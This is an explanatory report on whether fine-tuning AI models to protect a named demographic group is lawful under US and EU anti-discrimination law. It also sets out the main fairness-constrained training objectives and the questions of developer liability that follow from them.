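# Legal risk of fine-tuning AI models to protect a named group

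## What is a group welfare constraint, and what counts as discrimination?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, to change how it behaves. A developer trains the model on new examples, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better, or on a numerical reward for the wanted kind of output. The training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs score better. What the developer scores is the training objective, and it can include almost anything, such as accuracy, politeness, brevity, or the model's effect on a particular group of people.

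A group welfare constraint is any part of a training objective that makes the model's effect on a group's interests count in its own right. The group is a named group if the developer identifies it by a trait such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. For example, a developer imposes a group welfare constraint by fine-tuning a hiring model with a penalty for shortlists that contain too few women, or by telling the people who grade a chatbot's answers to mark down any answer that would harm disabled users, however good it is otherwise. A developer who rewards only accurate predictions does not impose one, because harm to a group then lowers the score only if the predictions are also less accurate. Women may well still benefit from this training if the old model was bad at judging them.

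The developer trains or modifies the model. The deployer, perhaps an employer, a bank or a hospital, uses it on people. They are often different companies.

### Why a developer might want one

The most obvious reason is that models have performed badly for some groups. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 US civil enforcement actions over algorithms. In one, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers. In another, homeowners alleged that State Farm's claims software predicted more fraud from Black policyholders and so subjected them to more scrutiny. These are allegations (Rite Aid settled), but they show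 the kind of defect a developer might want to remove through training.

A model can disadvantage a racial group even if race is not one of its inputs. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default. Where people shop, where they bank and which census tract they live in all help to predict default, partly because segregation and unequal inherited wealth have tied those facts to race. The model works as the lender intended, and Black applicants get fewer loans. Removing race from the data does not prevent this, which is one reason a developer might change the training objective instead.

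Legal duties create the same incentive. A deployer may be sued over the disparities its model produces, so it will prefer a vendor whose model produces smaller ones. New York City also requires audits of automated hiring tools. Some developers may also hold, as a stated value, that their product should not leave a disadvantaged group worse off, whether or not the law requires this.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

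US law has two main theories of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, bars employers from doing this because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin; other statutes cover age and disability. The employer need not be hostile. If it rejects a man because it wants more women on the team, it has treated him differently because of sex, though it may have a defence. A clear algorithmic example from Chien and colleagues' set is iTutor, which settled a claim that its recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

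Disparate impact discrimination occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The concept entered employment law through the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees. It held that good intent does not excuse a procedure that works as a "built-in headwind" for minorities and does not measure ability to do the job.

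In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win by leaving workers with the burden of disproving the employer's business justification. Congress responded in 1991 by writing disparate impact into the text of Title VII and requiring employers to prove their justification. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the three steps that a case now follows if it reaches summary judgment or trial in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

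In a hypothetical case, a thousand men and a thousand women apply for a job, and a ranking model advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women.

1. **Disparity.** The women must show that a particular practice, here the model, causes the gap. Pointing to a mostly male workforce is not enough, since many things could explain it.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer must then show that the model is job related and consistent with business necessity, for instance with evidence that its scores predict how well people later perform.
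3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, describes this as a practice that meets the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm.

Suppose a second version of the model predicts performance equally well and advances 290 men and 250 women. This version is a less discriminatory alternative, and fine-tuning with a group welfare constraint is one way to make it. A plaintiff can win at the third step by pointing to such a model, but the developer may have produced it by paying attention to sex, and the men who lost their places could then claim disparate treatment. The Supreme Court faced a version of this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute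 over a firefighters' promotion exam.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII sets no number for how large a gap counts at the first step. The usual starting point is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). In the example above, the model advances 30% of men and 21% of women, so the ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold. The second version, at 29% and 25%, meets the threshold with a ratio of about 0.86.

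The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is only 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, and the agencies may disregard differences based on such small numbers. With a hundred thousand applicants of each sex, a ratio of 0.9 could still count if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. Failing the test does not establish liability, because the second and third steps remain. The Guidelines apply to discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group, but not to the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination.

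Machine-learning researchers rely too heavily on the four-fifths rule, as Chien and colleagues complain. (Their paper mistakenly says that *Griggs* endorsed the rule; the Court decided *Griggs* seven years before the Guidelines existed.) A deeper problem is that selection rates are only one thing to compare. One could also compare how often the model wrongly rejects good candidates from each group, or whether a given score means the same thing for each group. Banks and colleagues point out that a model that does well on one of these measures typically cannot do well on the others, and disparate-impact doctrine gives little guidance on which disparity should matter most.

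Outside employment, the law on disparate impact varies by field. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In 2001 the Court ended private disparate-impact suits against programs that receive federal money, which left enforcement to agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule for those programs. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. A developer whose model ranks both tenants and borrowers therefore cannot assume that one legal analysis covers both uses.

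### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when a person is treated less favourably on a protected ground than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of reaching it are appropriate and necessary. Both definitions appear in the EU's equality directives, including the 2000 Racial Equality Directive and the 2000 Employment Equality Directive, which covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

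People often treat the pairs as equivalent, which mostly works for the hiring model above, but they differ. Indirect discrimination has no four-fifths rule. A court asks whether the disadvantage is justified, and in deciding whether the practice was necessary, it considers whether the employer could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. This roughly combines the second and third steps of the US test. EU legislation also expressly allows positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground.

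### Two ideas of what is wrong with discrimination

Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to a group welfare constraint partly because they disagree about what the rules are for. Some take the anticlassification view that discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by group, so an employer or a government should not treat anyone differently because of race or sex, even with a kind motive. Others take the antisubordination view that discrimination is wrong because it keeps some groups beneath others. They can accept, or even demand, attention to race where it helps to break down a hierarchy, and condemn it where it reinforces one.

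Both sides can find support in Title VII. The statute protects "any individual" from discrimination "because of" a trait, and the Office of Legal Counsel reads this as guaranteeing equal treatment, not equal outcomes. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) presents a history in which Title VII was also economic legislation meant to remedy Black unemployment and poverty. In the statute's first decade or so, courts required employers to prove strict business necessity for barriers to Black workers' advancement, even for seniority systems. *Griggs*, which stressed consequences, fits that history better than it fits the Office's reading.

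Anticlassification is easy to state, and it spares individuals from being burdened because of a history they did not make. Its weakness is that it misses cases like the lender's model, which produces a racial gap even though no one classified anybody by race. Antisubordination handles that case easily, but it requires someone to decide which groups count as subordinated, in which settings, and until when. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects on practical grounds that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on one group or another, so an employer worried about liability will start making decisions with racial totals in mind.

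Banks and colleagues describe an employer that tests a screening model, finds that white applicants pass far more often than Black applicants, and retrains it on reweighted data to narrow the gap. On the antisubordination view, this is what a responsible employer should do. On the anticlassification view, it looks suspect because the employer changed its practice in response to the racial result. If the groups were reversed, so that the retraining protected white applicants, the anticlassification view would lead to the same conclusion, but the antisubordination view would most likely lead to the opposite one.

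Even among people who accept anticlassification, the retraining case is open because it depends on the stage at which classification occurs. If consulting race during training is already a classification, the employer has a legal problem as soon as it reweights the data. If a classification requires the finished model to treat two applicants differently because of race, a model that never receives anyone's race may be lawful. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that race-aware correction of a model need not involve racial classification, while Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to see most algorithmic fairness methods as affirmative action. A model can produce racial gaps, or rely on proxies for race, without any person thinking about race, but a developer who writes a group welfare constraint for a named group does so with that group in mind.

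The Supreme Court has moved a long way toward anticlassification, most visibly when it ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. How far that shift applies to private companies training AI models is a separate question.

### Which legal sources outrank which

The change to disparate impact was narrower than law-firm headlines about its death suggested in the summer of 2026. To see why, one needs to know which sources of US law take precedence over others.

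The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and affects private companies only indirectly, for instance when a statute pushes them to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A disparate impact claim therefore has to rest on a statute, and the Constitution would override that statute if a court found that the two conflicted.

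Statutes come next, and Title VII binds private employers directly. Courts decide what the Constitution and statutes mean, and the Supreme Court has the final say. Regulations rank below statutes and bind the public only if Congress gave the agency the power to make binding rules and the agency followed the required procedure. Congress did not give the EEOC that power over what counts as discrimination under Title VII, so the Uniform Guidelines are the agency's interpretation, which courts may or may not find persuasive. Technical guidance, published plans and legal opinions written inside the government rank lowest.

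The June 9, 2026 opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, belongs in that last category. The office concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into race-based decisions. It would also narrow the statutory test. At step two, almost any rational business purpose would suffice, and at step three, the plaintiff would need particular evidence of an equally effective alternative. Under the Guidelines, by contrast, an employer that validates a test should itself look for alternatives with less impact.

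The opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It does not bind courts and, as Banks and colleagues stress, cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments. But at least one other agency has acted on it. The OPM (2026), which manages federal personnel, cited the opinion when it removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC had begun to retreat before the opinion appeared, when it took down a 2023 document that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) links that removal to the chair's pledge to comply with an executive order.

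The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive version of the Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, so on that timetable the text would still be in force in early December. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) explains that an agenda entry has no legal force. Even if the EEOC completed the rescission, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring the statutory claim. A company with a biased hiring model faces less risk from the EEOC than it did in 2023, but it can still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant.

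In the EU, the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights rank highest. Below them are regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies to companies directly. A directive requires each member state to pass national law that achieves a given result, so a rejected applicant in France or Germany will usually sue under a national statute. The Court of Justice of the European Union settles what EU law means, and the European Commission's guidelines do not bind it.

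A developer who fine-tunes a model to protect a named group deliberately takes a protected trait into account, possibly to remove a disadvantage that the law also prohibits. The question is when US and EU law would treat that training as lawful bias mitigation and when as an unlawful preference for the group.

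## How can a fine-tuning objective protect a named group?

A developer who wants to protect a group has to turn that aim into something a training program can score. There are at least six ways to do this, and they differ on three points that matter legally: whether the objective names a group, whether the same rule applies to every group, and whether the finished model receives group data when a deployer uses it.

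### The usual objective

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives every answer a score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, while a penalty holds it near the original model:

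maximise R(π) − β · D(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and R(π) is the average score of π's answers. D(π, π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities for possible answers have drifted from π₀'s. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. A very large β leaves the model essentially unchanged, while a very small one may let it lose useful skills or exploit mistakes in the reward model. For a hiring model, R could instead be the accuracy of its predictions.

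This formula has no term for any group, but R is an average, so whoever supplies most of the comparisons has most of the influence. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted their choices about equally well (67% and 70%). When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

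To include a group in the objective, the developer needs a measure of how well the model serves it. This measure, U_g, is the average welfare of group g under the model. In practice, U_g has to be something measurable, such as the share of the group's applicants who get interviews, the accuracy of the answers its members receive, or how closely the answers match what its members say they prefer. These are crude proxies for welfare, and the choice between them can matter as much as the choice of formula. Below, J(π) is the entire usual objective, including the drift penalty.

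### Floors and fixed weights

The most direct method is a floor:

maximise J(π), subject to U_g(π) ≥ τ

The developer picks a minimum τ, say 90% accuracy for users over 70, and looks for the best model that meets it. Training programs usually handle this by moving the floor into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which cannot be negative:

J(π) + λ · (U_g(π) − τ)

Training then alternates between adjusting the model to raise this sum and adjusting λ, which goes up if the group is below the floor and down if the group is above it. If the usual objective would have met the floor, λ falls to zero and the floor has no effect. Otherwise λ settles at the amount of J the developer gives up for each further unit of τ. A positive λ therefore acts as an extra weight on that group's interests.

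Suppose 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B compete for 100 interviews. The base model picks 72 from A (12%) and 28 from B (7%). The ratio of these selection rates is 0.58, well below the four-fifths guideline. The developer adds a floor requiring B's rate to be at least 0.8 of A's. The nearest split that meets it is 65 from A (10.8%) and 35 from B (8.75%), a ratio of 0.81. (A split of 66 and 34 falls short, with a ratio of 0.77.) Because the number of interviews is fixed, giving seven more to B means that seven people in A lose an interview the base model would have given them.

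The multiplier works here like a bonus for applicants from B. Suppose the best applicant from A who now misses out has a predicted 52% chance of doing the job well, and the weakest applicant from B who gets in has a predicted 48% chance. For the second to displace the first, the floor must give applicants from B a bonus of at least four percentage points. By the model's predictions, the employer loses a little expected performance. But if the model learned from managers who underrated people from B, those predictions are wrong and the employer may gain from the exchange.

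With fixed weights, the developer chooses the weight directly:

maximise Σ w_g · U_g(π) − β · D(π, π₀)

The sum runs over all the groups. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a version of this sum in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* to train a model that detects glaucoma from photographs of the retina. They weighted each ethnic group by the inverse of its share of the data, up to a cap of ten. Hispanic patients, at 4% of the data, reached the cap, while non-Hispanic patients, at 90%, got a weight of about 1.1. The formula favours whichever groups are small and doesn't single out Hispanic patients. A developer could just as easily set a weight of two for women and one for men.

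A floor and a fixed weight can lead to the same model. When the developer sets a floor, they decide the group's minimum result beforehand, and the weight needed to reach it is determined during training. If they fix the weight instead, they decide beforehand how much the group counts and accept whatever result follows.

### Helping whichever group is worst off

A developer can also protect the group at the bottom without deciding in advance which group that is:

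maximise (the smallest U_g(π)) − β · D(π, π₀)

Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. At each training step, their program finds the group that the current model serves worst and updates the model for that group. The program sorts annotators into clusters by their choices, trains a reward model for each cluster, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing, so it does not need group labels.

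Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, a method for minimising the error of whichever group has the largest error. Researchers had earlier applied it to image classifiers. Ramesh and colleagues' version keeps a weight for every group and updates it as training goes on:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × error), rescaled so that the weights sum to one

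A group with persistent errors gains influence step by step, at a speed controlled by the number η and with a correction for the group's size. Their method also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the finished model, unlike Chakraborty and colleagues' model, is designed to receive that information when someone uses it.

There are compromises between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, build on a formula that combines the groups' rewards, r_g, using one adjustable number, α:

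(1/α) · log(the average over groups of exp(α · r_g))

As α approaches zero, this becomes the plain average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. For two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.70, the minimum is 0.50, and an α of −10 gives about 0.57. APPA replaces the single α with a separate weight for each group. A group's weight rises as its past rewards fall, and no group's weight ever reaches zero.

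A worst-off rule favors whichever group is worst off, which can produce results its supporters may not expect. Srewa and colleagues trained models to match the survey opinions of American demographic groups. After training, one model matched men least well of the eight groups they plotted for it, so a worst-off rule applied to those eight would have prioritized men next. In the hiring example, with selection rates as the measure of welfare, the rule would move twelve interviews instead of seven, giving 60 to A and 40 to B, because any other split leaves one group below 10%.

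### Penalising the gap

A gap penalty treats a difference between groups as bad in itself, whichever group is ahead:

maximise J(π) − λ · |U_A(π) − U_B(π)|

This formula rewards a model for shrinking the gap, whether it does better for the worst-served group or worse for the best-served group. Gu and colleagues, who also tried a gap penalty, show that it pushes predictions for the worst-served group towards the right answer and predictions for the best-served group away from it.

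Suppose a chatbot gives health advice with 92% accuracy to group A and 80% to group B. The developer fine-tunes it on better examples of how diseases appear in B, which raises accuracy for B to 90%. Accuracy for A stays the same, because improving answers for one group doesn't require worsening them for the other. Errors per thousand answers to B fall from 200 to 100, and the gap between the groups shrinks from twelve points to two. But a chatbot that was 80% accurate for everyone would have no gap, and with a large enough λ the formula would rank it above the fine-tuned one.

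This also happens with real measures. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which concerns models that write reports on chest X-rays, finds that several models with small demographic gaps write much worse reports overall than the leading models, so a model that serves everyone badly can look fair. Harming A does not help a developer meet a 90% floor for B or score better under a worst-off rule, though the worst-off rule still allows A's accuracy to fall as long as A stays ahead of B.

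A gap penalty that looks symmetric can also single out a group. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under a limit on how far any two groups may differ. To save computation, they compare every group with one reference group. They let the developer set a separate tolerance for each comparison to enforce "stricter fairness for vulnerable groups", and using that option singles out those groups.

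### Penalising a failed swap test

A swap test changes only the group marker in a prompt, for example by turning "he" into "she", and checks whether the output changes. The developer can build the test into training:

maximise J(π) − λ · (the average difference between the answers to x and x′)

Here x and x′ are the two versions of the prompt. Measuring the difference is the difficult part. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), based on work done at Meta, first compares the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, but this penalises harmless changes, such as a different pronoun. It then compares reward scores instead, using the penalty ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to each version. If answers about a male patient average 7 and answers about a female patient average 5, the penalty is 2,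 and training pushes the first score down and the second up.

The reward model may score the same advice differently when the prompt mentions a woman. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting both sets of answers to refer to the same person and scoring them under the same prompt. Sex or race should sometimes change the answer, as sex does for a question about pregnancy, so they built about 2,500 pairs of prompts, labelled each pair by whether the trait mattered, and trained for matching answers only where it did not.

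Of the six objectives, a swap penalty is the least like a group welfare constraint, because it allows two equally bad answers. It also penalizes only differences that the group marker itself causes. If the 72–28 split in the hiring example comes from years of experience, changing an applicant's stated group has no effect, and the split remains.

### Written principles

Finally, a developer can write down a principle in ordinary language, such as "prefer the answer less likely to harm disabled users". Another model then applies the principle, either by writing and revising training examples or by grading the answers of the model in training. Anthropic made this approach well known in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. If C(π) is the average grade for following the principle, the objective becomes:

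maximise J(π) + λ · C(π)

A fine-tuning objective can protect a group with a principle that applies equally to everyone, such as "avoid stereotypes about any religion", or with one that favors the group, such as "give extra weight to the interests of Muslim users". The wording is a poor guide to how much weight the trained model will give the group, because that depends on how the grading model interprets the principle and how many training examples it affects. The developer may not know the weight without testing the trained model.

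| Method | Does it name a group? | Is the rule symmetric? | Does the deployed model need group data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Usually | Only if every group has the same floor | No |
| Fixed weights | Yes if set by hand; less directly if set by group size | Not if set by hand; a size formula is symmetric but favours small groups | No |
| Worst-off rule | It may list groups, but picks no favourite | Yes | In some versions |
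| Gap penalty | It lists groups, but picks no favourite | Yes, unless tolerances differ | Optional |
| Swap penalty | It names a trait, but picks no favourite | Yes | No, though prompts may contain it |
| Written principle | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | No, though prompts may contain it |

A fine-tuning objective can take account of demographic groups without naming them. *EQPO* (2025), a method for training medical models, gives more weight to patients from under-represented subgroups. If the data lack demographic labels, it clusters the patients and weights the clusters instead. In tests where the researchers hid the labels, the clusters corresponded to the hidden demographic traits. A developer using such a method could therefore weight patients by something close to race or sex without recording either.

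### What the gains cost other groups

Most of the experiments found sizeable gains for the worst-served group and small losses for everyone else. These results are encouraging, but the experiments used small models and often simulated people, and many measured whether a model matches a group's tastes or opinions rather than whether it improves the group's welfare.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge how often their fine-tuned models' answers beat the original model's. In one dataset with a ten-to-one majority, ordinary training won 56% of the time by the majority's preferences but 45% by the minority's, so the minority would have been better off with the original model. The worst-off rule won 58% of the time for the majority and 56% for the minority. Across three datasets, the rule's majority win rate was at most about one point below the best that ordinary training achieved with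 any mix of annotators. The test used only 50 prompts, so a one-point difference means very little.

Srewa and colleagues found that adaptive weighting improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. Considering only the minimum score could help that group slightly more, but lower the average much further. In one test, a model ranked the possible answers to American survey questions. The worst-served group scored 0.294 under the minimum rule and 0.285 under adaptive weighting, while the average score was 0.434 under the minimum rule and 0.499 under adaptive weighting. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that their worst-case objective may be too conservative, and they offer a setting that gives up some worst-case protection for better average performance.

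Whether adaptive weighting leaves any group worse off depends on what it is compared with. In Srewa and colleagues' plot of one model's results, all eight American groups did better under adaptive weighting than under the original model, but some would have done even better if the developer had averaged the rewards. Even if the developer truthfully tells members of those groups that fine-tuning helped them, they can correctly object that a different objective would have helped them more.

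Ordinary training can also affect groups unequally. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved their model's answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Their swap penalties reduced those differences and preserved overall quality.

Choi and colleagues tested three small models on questions that invite stereotypes but give too little information for an answer. Their best-performing constraint cut the bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 on one model, from 11.9 to 9.0 on another, and from 11.4 to 8.0 on the third. Accuracy sometimes rose and never fell by two points or more. This is a good result for the average user, but overall accuracy does not show which group's answers became less accurate.

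The medical result is weak. Gu and colleagues used group weights to cut the accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 3.8 to 1.2 percentage points, which they describe as a 69% reduction. But the model was right only 53% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The reduction could also easily be luck, because it comes from one training run and the test set held only about 86 Hispanic patients, so a single diagnosis moves that group's accuracy by more than a point.

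Every group can also gain. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, trained a separate reward model for each of three taste clusters among 60 simulated raters. Accuracy rose by 28 and 33 percentage points for the two clusters they call minorities and by 7 for the majority. The single reward model they started from was right 47% of the time when choosing between two answers, which left plenty of room to improve. A system with separate reward models has to work out which cluster each user belongs to. If the clusters were based on race or sex instead of taste, it would be sorting users by a protected trait.

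None of these experiments involves a fixed number of places. For health advice, one has to measure how much group A loses, and it may lose nothing. For the 100 interviews, group A loses one interview for each one that group B gains, so no experiment is needed.

### Group-blind models can still sort people by proxy

Developers often prefer group-aware training with group-blind use. They use race or sex to calculate a floor, a weight or a gap during training, but the model never receives it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that withholding this information gives less assurance of equal treatment than it appears to. If a model must select more women but does not receive sex as an input, it has to favour features that are more common among women.

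In one simulated hiring dataset, past employers had looked only at experience. Men averaged about eleven years of experience and women about five, and women generally had longer hair. An existing group-blind method brought the two hiring rates close together by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience who would have been hired on experience alone, and it accepted some long-haired men who would have been rejected.

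The hair-length example is deliberately silly, so the researchers also used real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so they added discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's results to rejections. They then trained a model on the altered data with a group-blind correction. It rejected 43 applicants whom an uncorrected model accepted, including five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. The correction worked partly through inferred gender, even though the data revealed gender only weakly.

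The alternative is to use group membership openly and set a separate threshold for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate thresholds give the most accurate decisions possible for any required ratio between selection rates, if the predicted probabilities are right. In the hiring example, that means interviewing the top 65 applicants from A and the top 35 from B. The seven lowest-ranked of A's original 72 lose their interviews, and nobody in B does. A group-blind model could reach the same split by dropping a strong applicant from B whose CV resembles those in A and adding a weak applicant from A whose CV resembles those in B. In the admissions data, the group-blind method could raise women's admission rate to at most 78% of men's. Separate thresholds could raise it to about 100% while reducing accuracy by less than one point.

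The method that hides the group from the model can be less accurate and can hurt some of the people it should help. The method that avoids both problems openly treats people differently by group. Lipton and colleagues note that if the other features completely reveal group membership, a group-blind model can reproduce any rule that uses it. They think such a model deserves at least as much legal suspicion as one that receives the trait directly.

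This objection does not apply to every group-blind correction. The base model may have relied on a feature that does not predict performance, like the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. Training can then reduce B's disadvantage by dropping that feature, without anyone having to guess who belongs to B. Telling the two cases apart requires checking which features gained or lost weight.

Language models make the guessing much easier. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted the essays, letters, CVs and transcripts into embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. Given the embeddings of one random man and one random woman, a simple model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other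 obvious clues, it still succeeded 81% of the time.

They also tried to remove gender from the embeddings mathematically. If that worked perfectly, each sex would be selected in exact proportion to its share of the applicant pool, even if one sex were better qualified, and they warn that this could itself be illegal balancing. In another approach, they averaged each applicant's predicted scores as a man and as a woman, which guarantees that the model passes the swap test but penalised women. The uncorrected model had scored female versions of applications slightly higher, apparently because gender was a proxy for real qualifications that the embeddings had missed, and averaging removed that advantage.

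The approach that worked best set no target for either sex. Isley and colleagues drew up 396 criteria with the admissions staff, had a language model score each application on them, and trained the prediction model on those scores. Even when the researchers biased the training data towards men, this model admitted the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes of any model they tried. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, and the same office had helped write the criteria.

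## Who could be held liable, and what would prove unequal treatment?

In the hiring example, seven applicants from group A lose their interviews because of a floor for group B. None of them has a claim against anyone when the training run ends. A vendor still has to build the model into a product, an employer has to buy it and turn it on, and an applicant has to send in a CV. The model then gives the CV a low score, and a recruiter or an automatic rule rejects it. Title VII mostly regulates the final steps. It prohibits refusing to hire someone because of a protected trait, and sorting applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities.

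### Why training alone seldom injures anyone

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for this because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. Similarly, a biased model that nobody has used probably hasn't caused the kind of injury needed to sue for damages.

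Standing is easier to establish once an employer uses the model, because an applicant may not have to prove that they would otherwise have got the job. In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let applicants join the main US lawsuit over AI hiring as a group. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces Lin's reasoning to the allegation that the applicants had to compete on unequal footing. In the hiring example, all 535 people the employer rejects from group A could make the same allegation. But the 528 who would have been rejected anyway would probably recover little.

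A legislature can impose liability earlier. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Colorado's 2024 AI statute required developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. Only the state attorney general could enforce it, so no rejected applicant had to come forward, as someone usually must under the older civil rights statutes.

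### Can a developer be the employer's agent?

A developer is rarely the applicant's employer, but in February 2023 Derek Mobley sued one, Workday, and none of the employers that had rejected him. Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

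The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) considers two arguments that Title VII covers Workday. Judge Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley, the plaintiff, had found the job postings himself. Screening people who have already applied is not enough. A developer whose model searches for candidates and suggests them to recruiters would be easier to describe as an agency.

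The other argument, that Workday was an agent, succeeded. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the statutes on age and disability discrimination do the same. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether a person or a program performs the function.

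This rule does not cover most software vendors. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker did not help choose whom to hire. Workday's software, by contrast, recommends some candidates and rejects others, according to Mobley.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers who buy it knowing. The lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The same would be true if the tool secretly favoured those graduates, because the employers still wouldn't know.

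Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that supervisors are not personally liable as agents under Title VII. Lin replied that *Miller* was meant to protect individuals with limited resources, and that employers already tightly control supervisors. Neither point applies to a large vendor.

A more technical difficulty is that in ordinary agency law the principal has a right to control the agent, but an employer cannot see inside Workday's model, let alone direct it. Chang answers that this right can exist even if the principal seldom uses it. Customers can reconfigure a feature, override a result or cancel the contract. Chang also argues that the theory does not depend on the EEOC's views, because "agent" is an old common-law term and courts must give it its usual meaning. The theory should therefore survive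 the EEOC's withdrawal of its AI guidance and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

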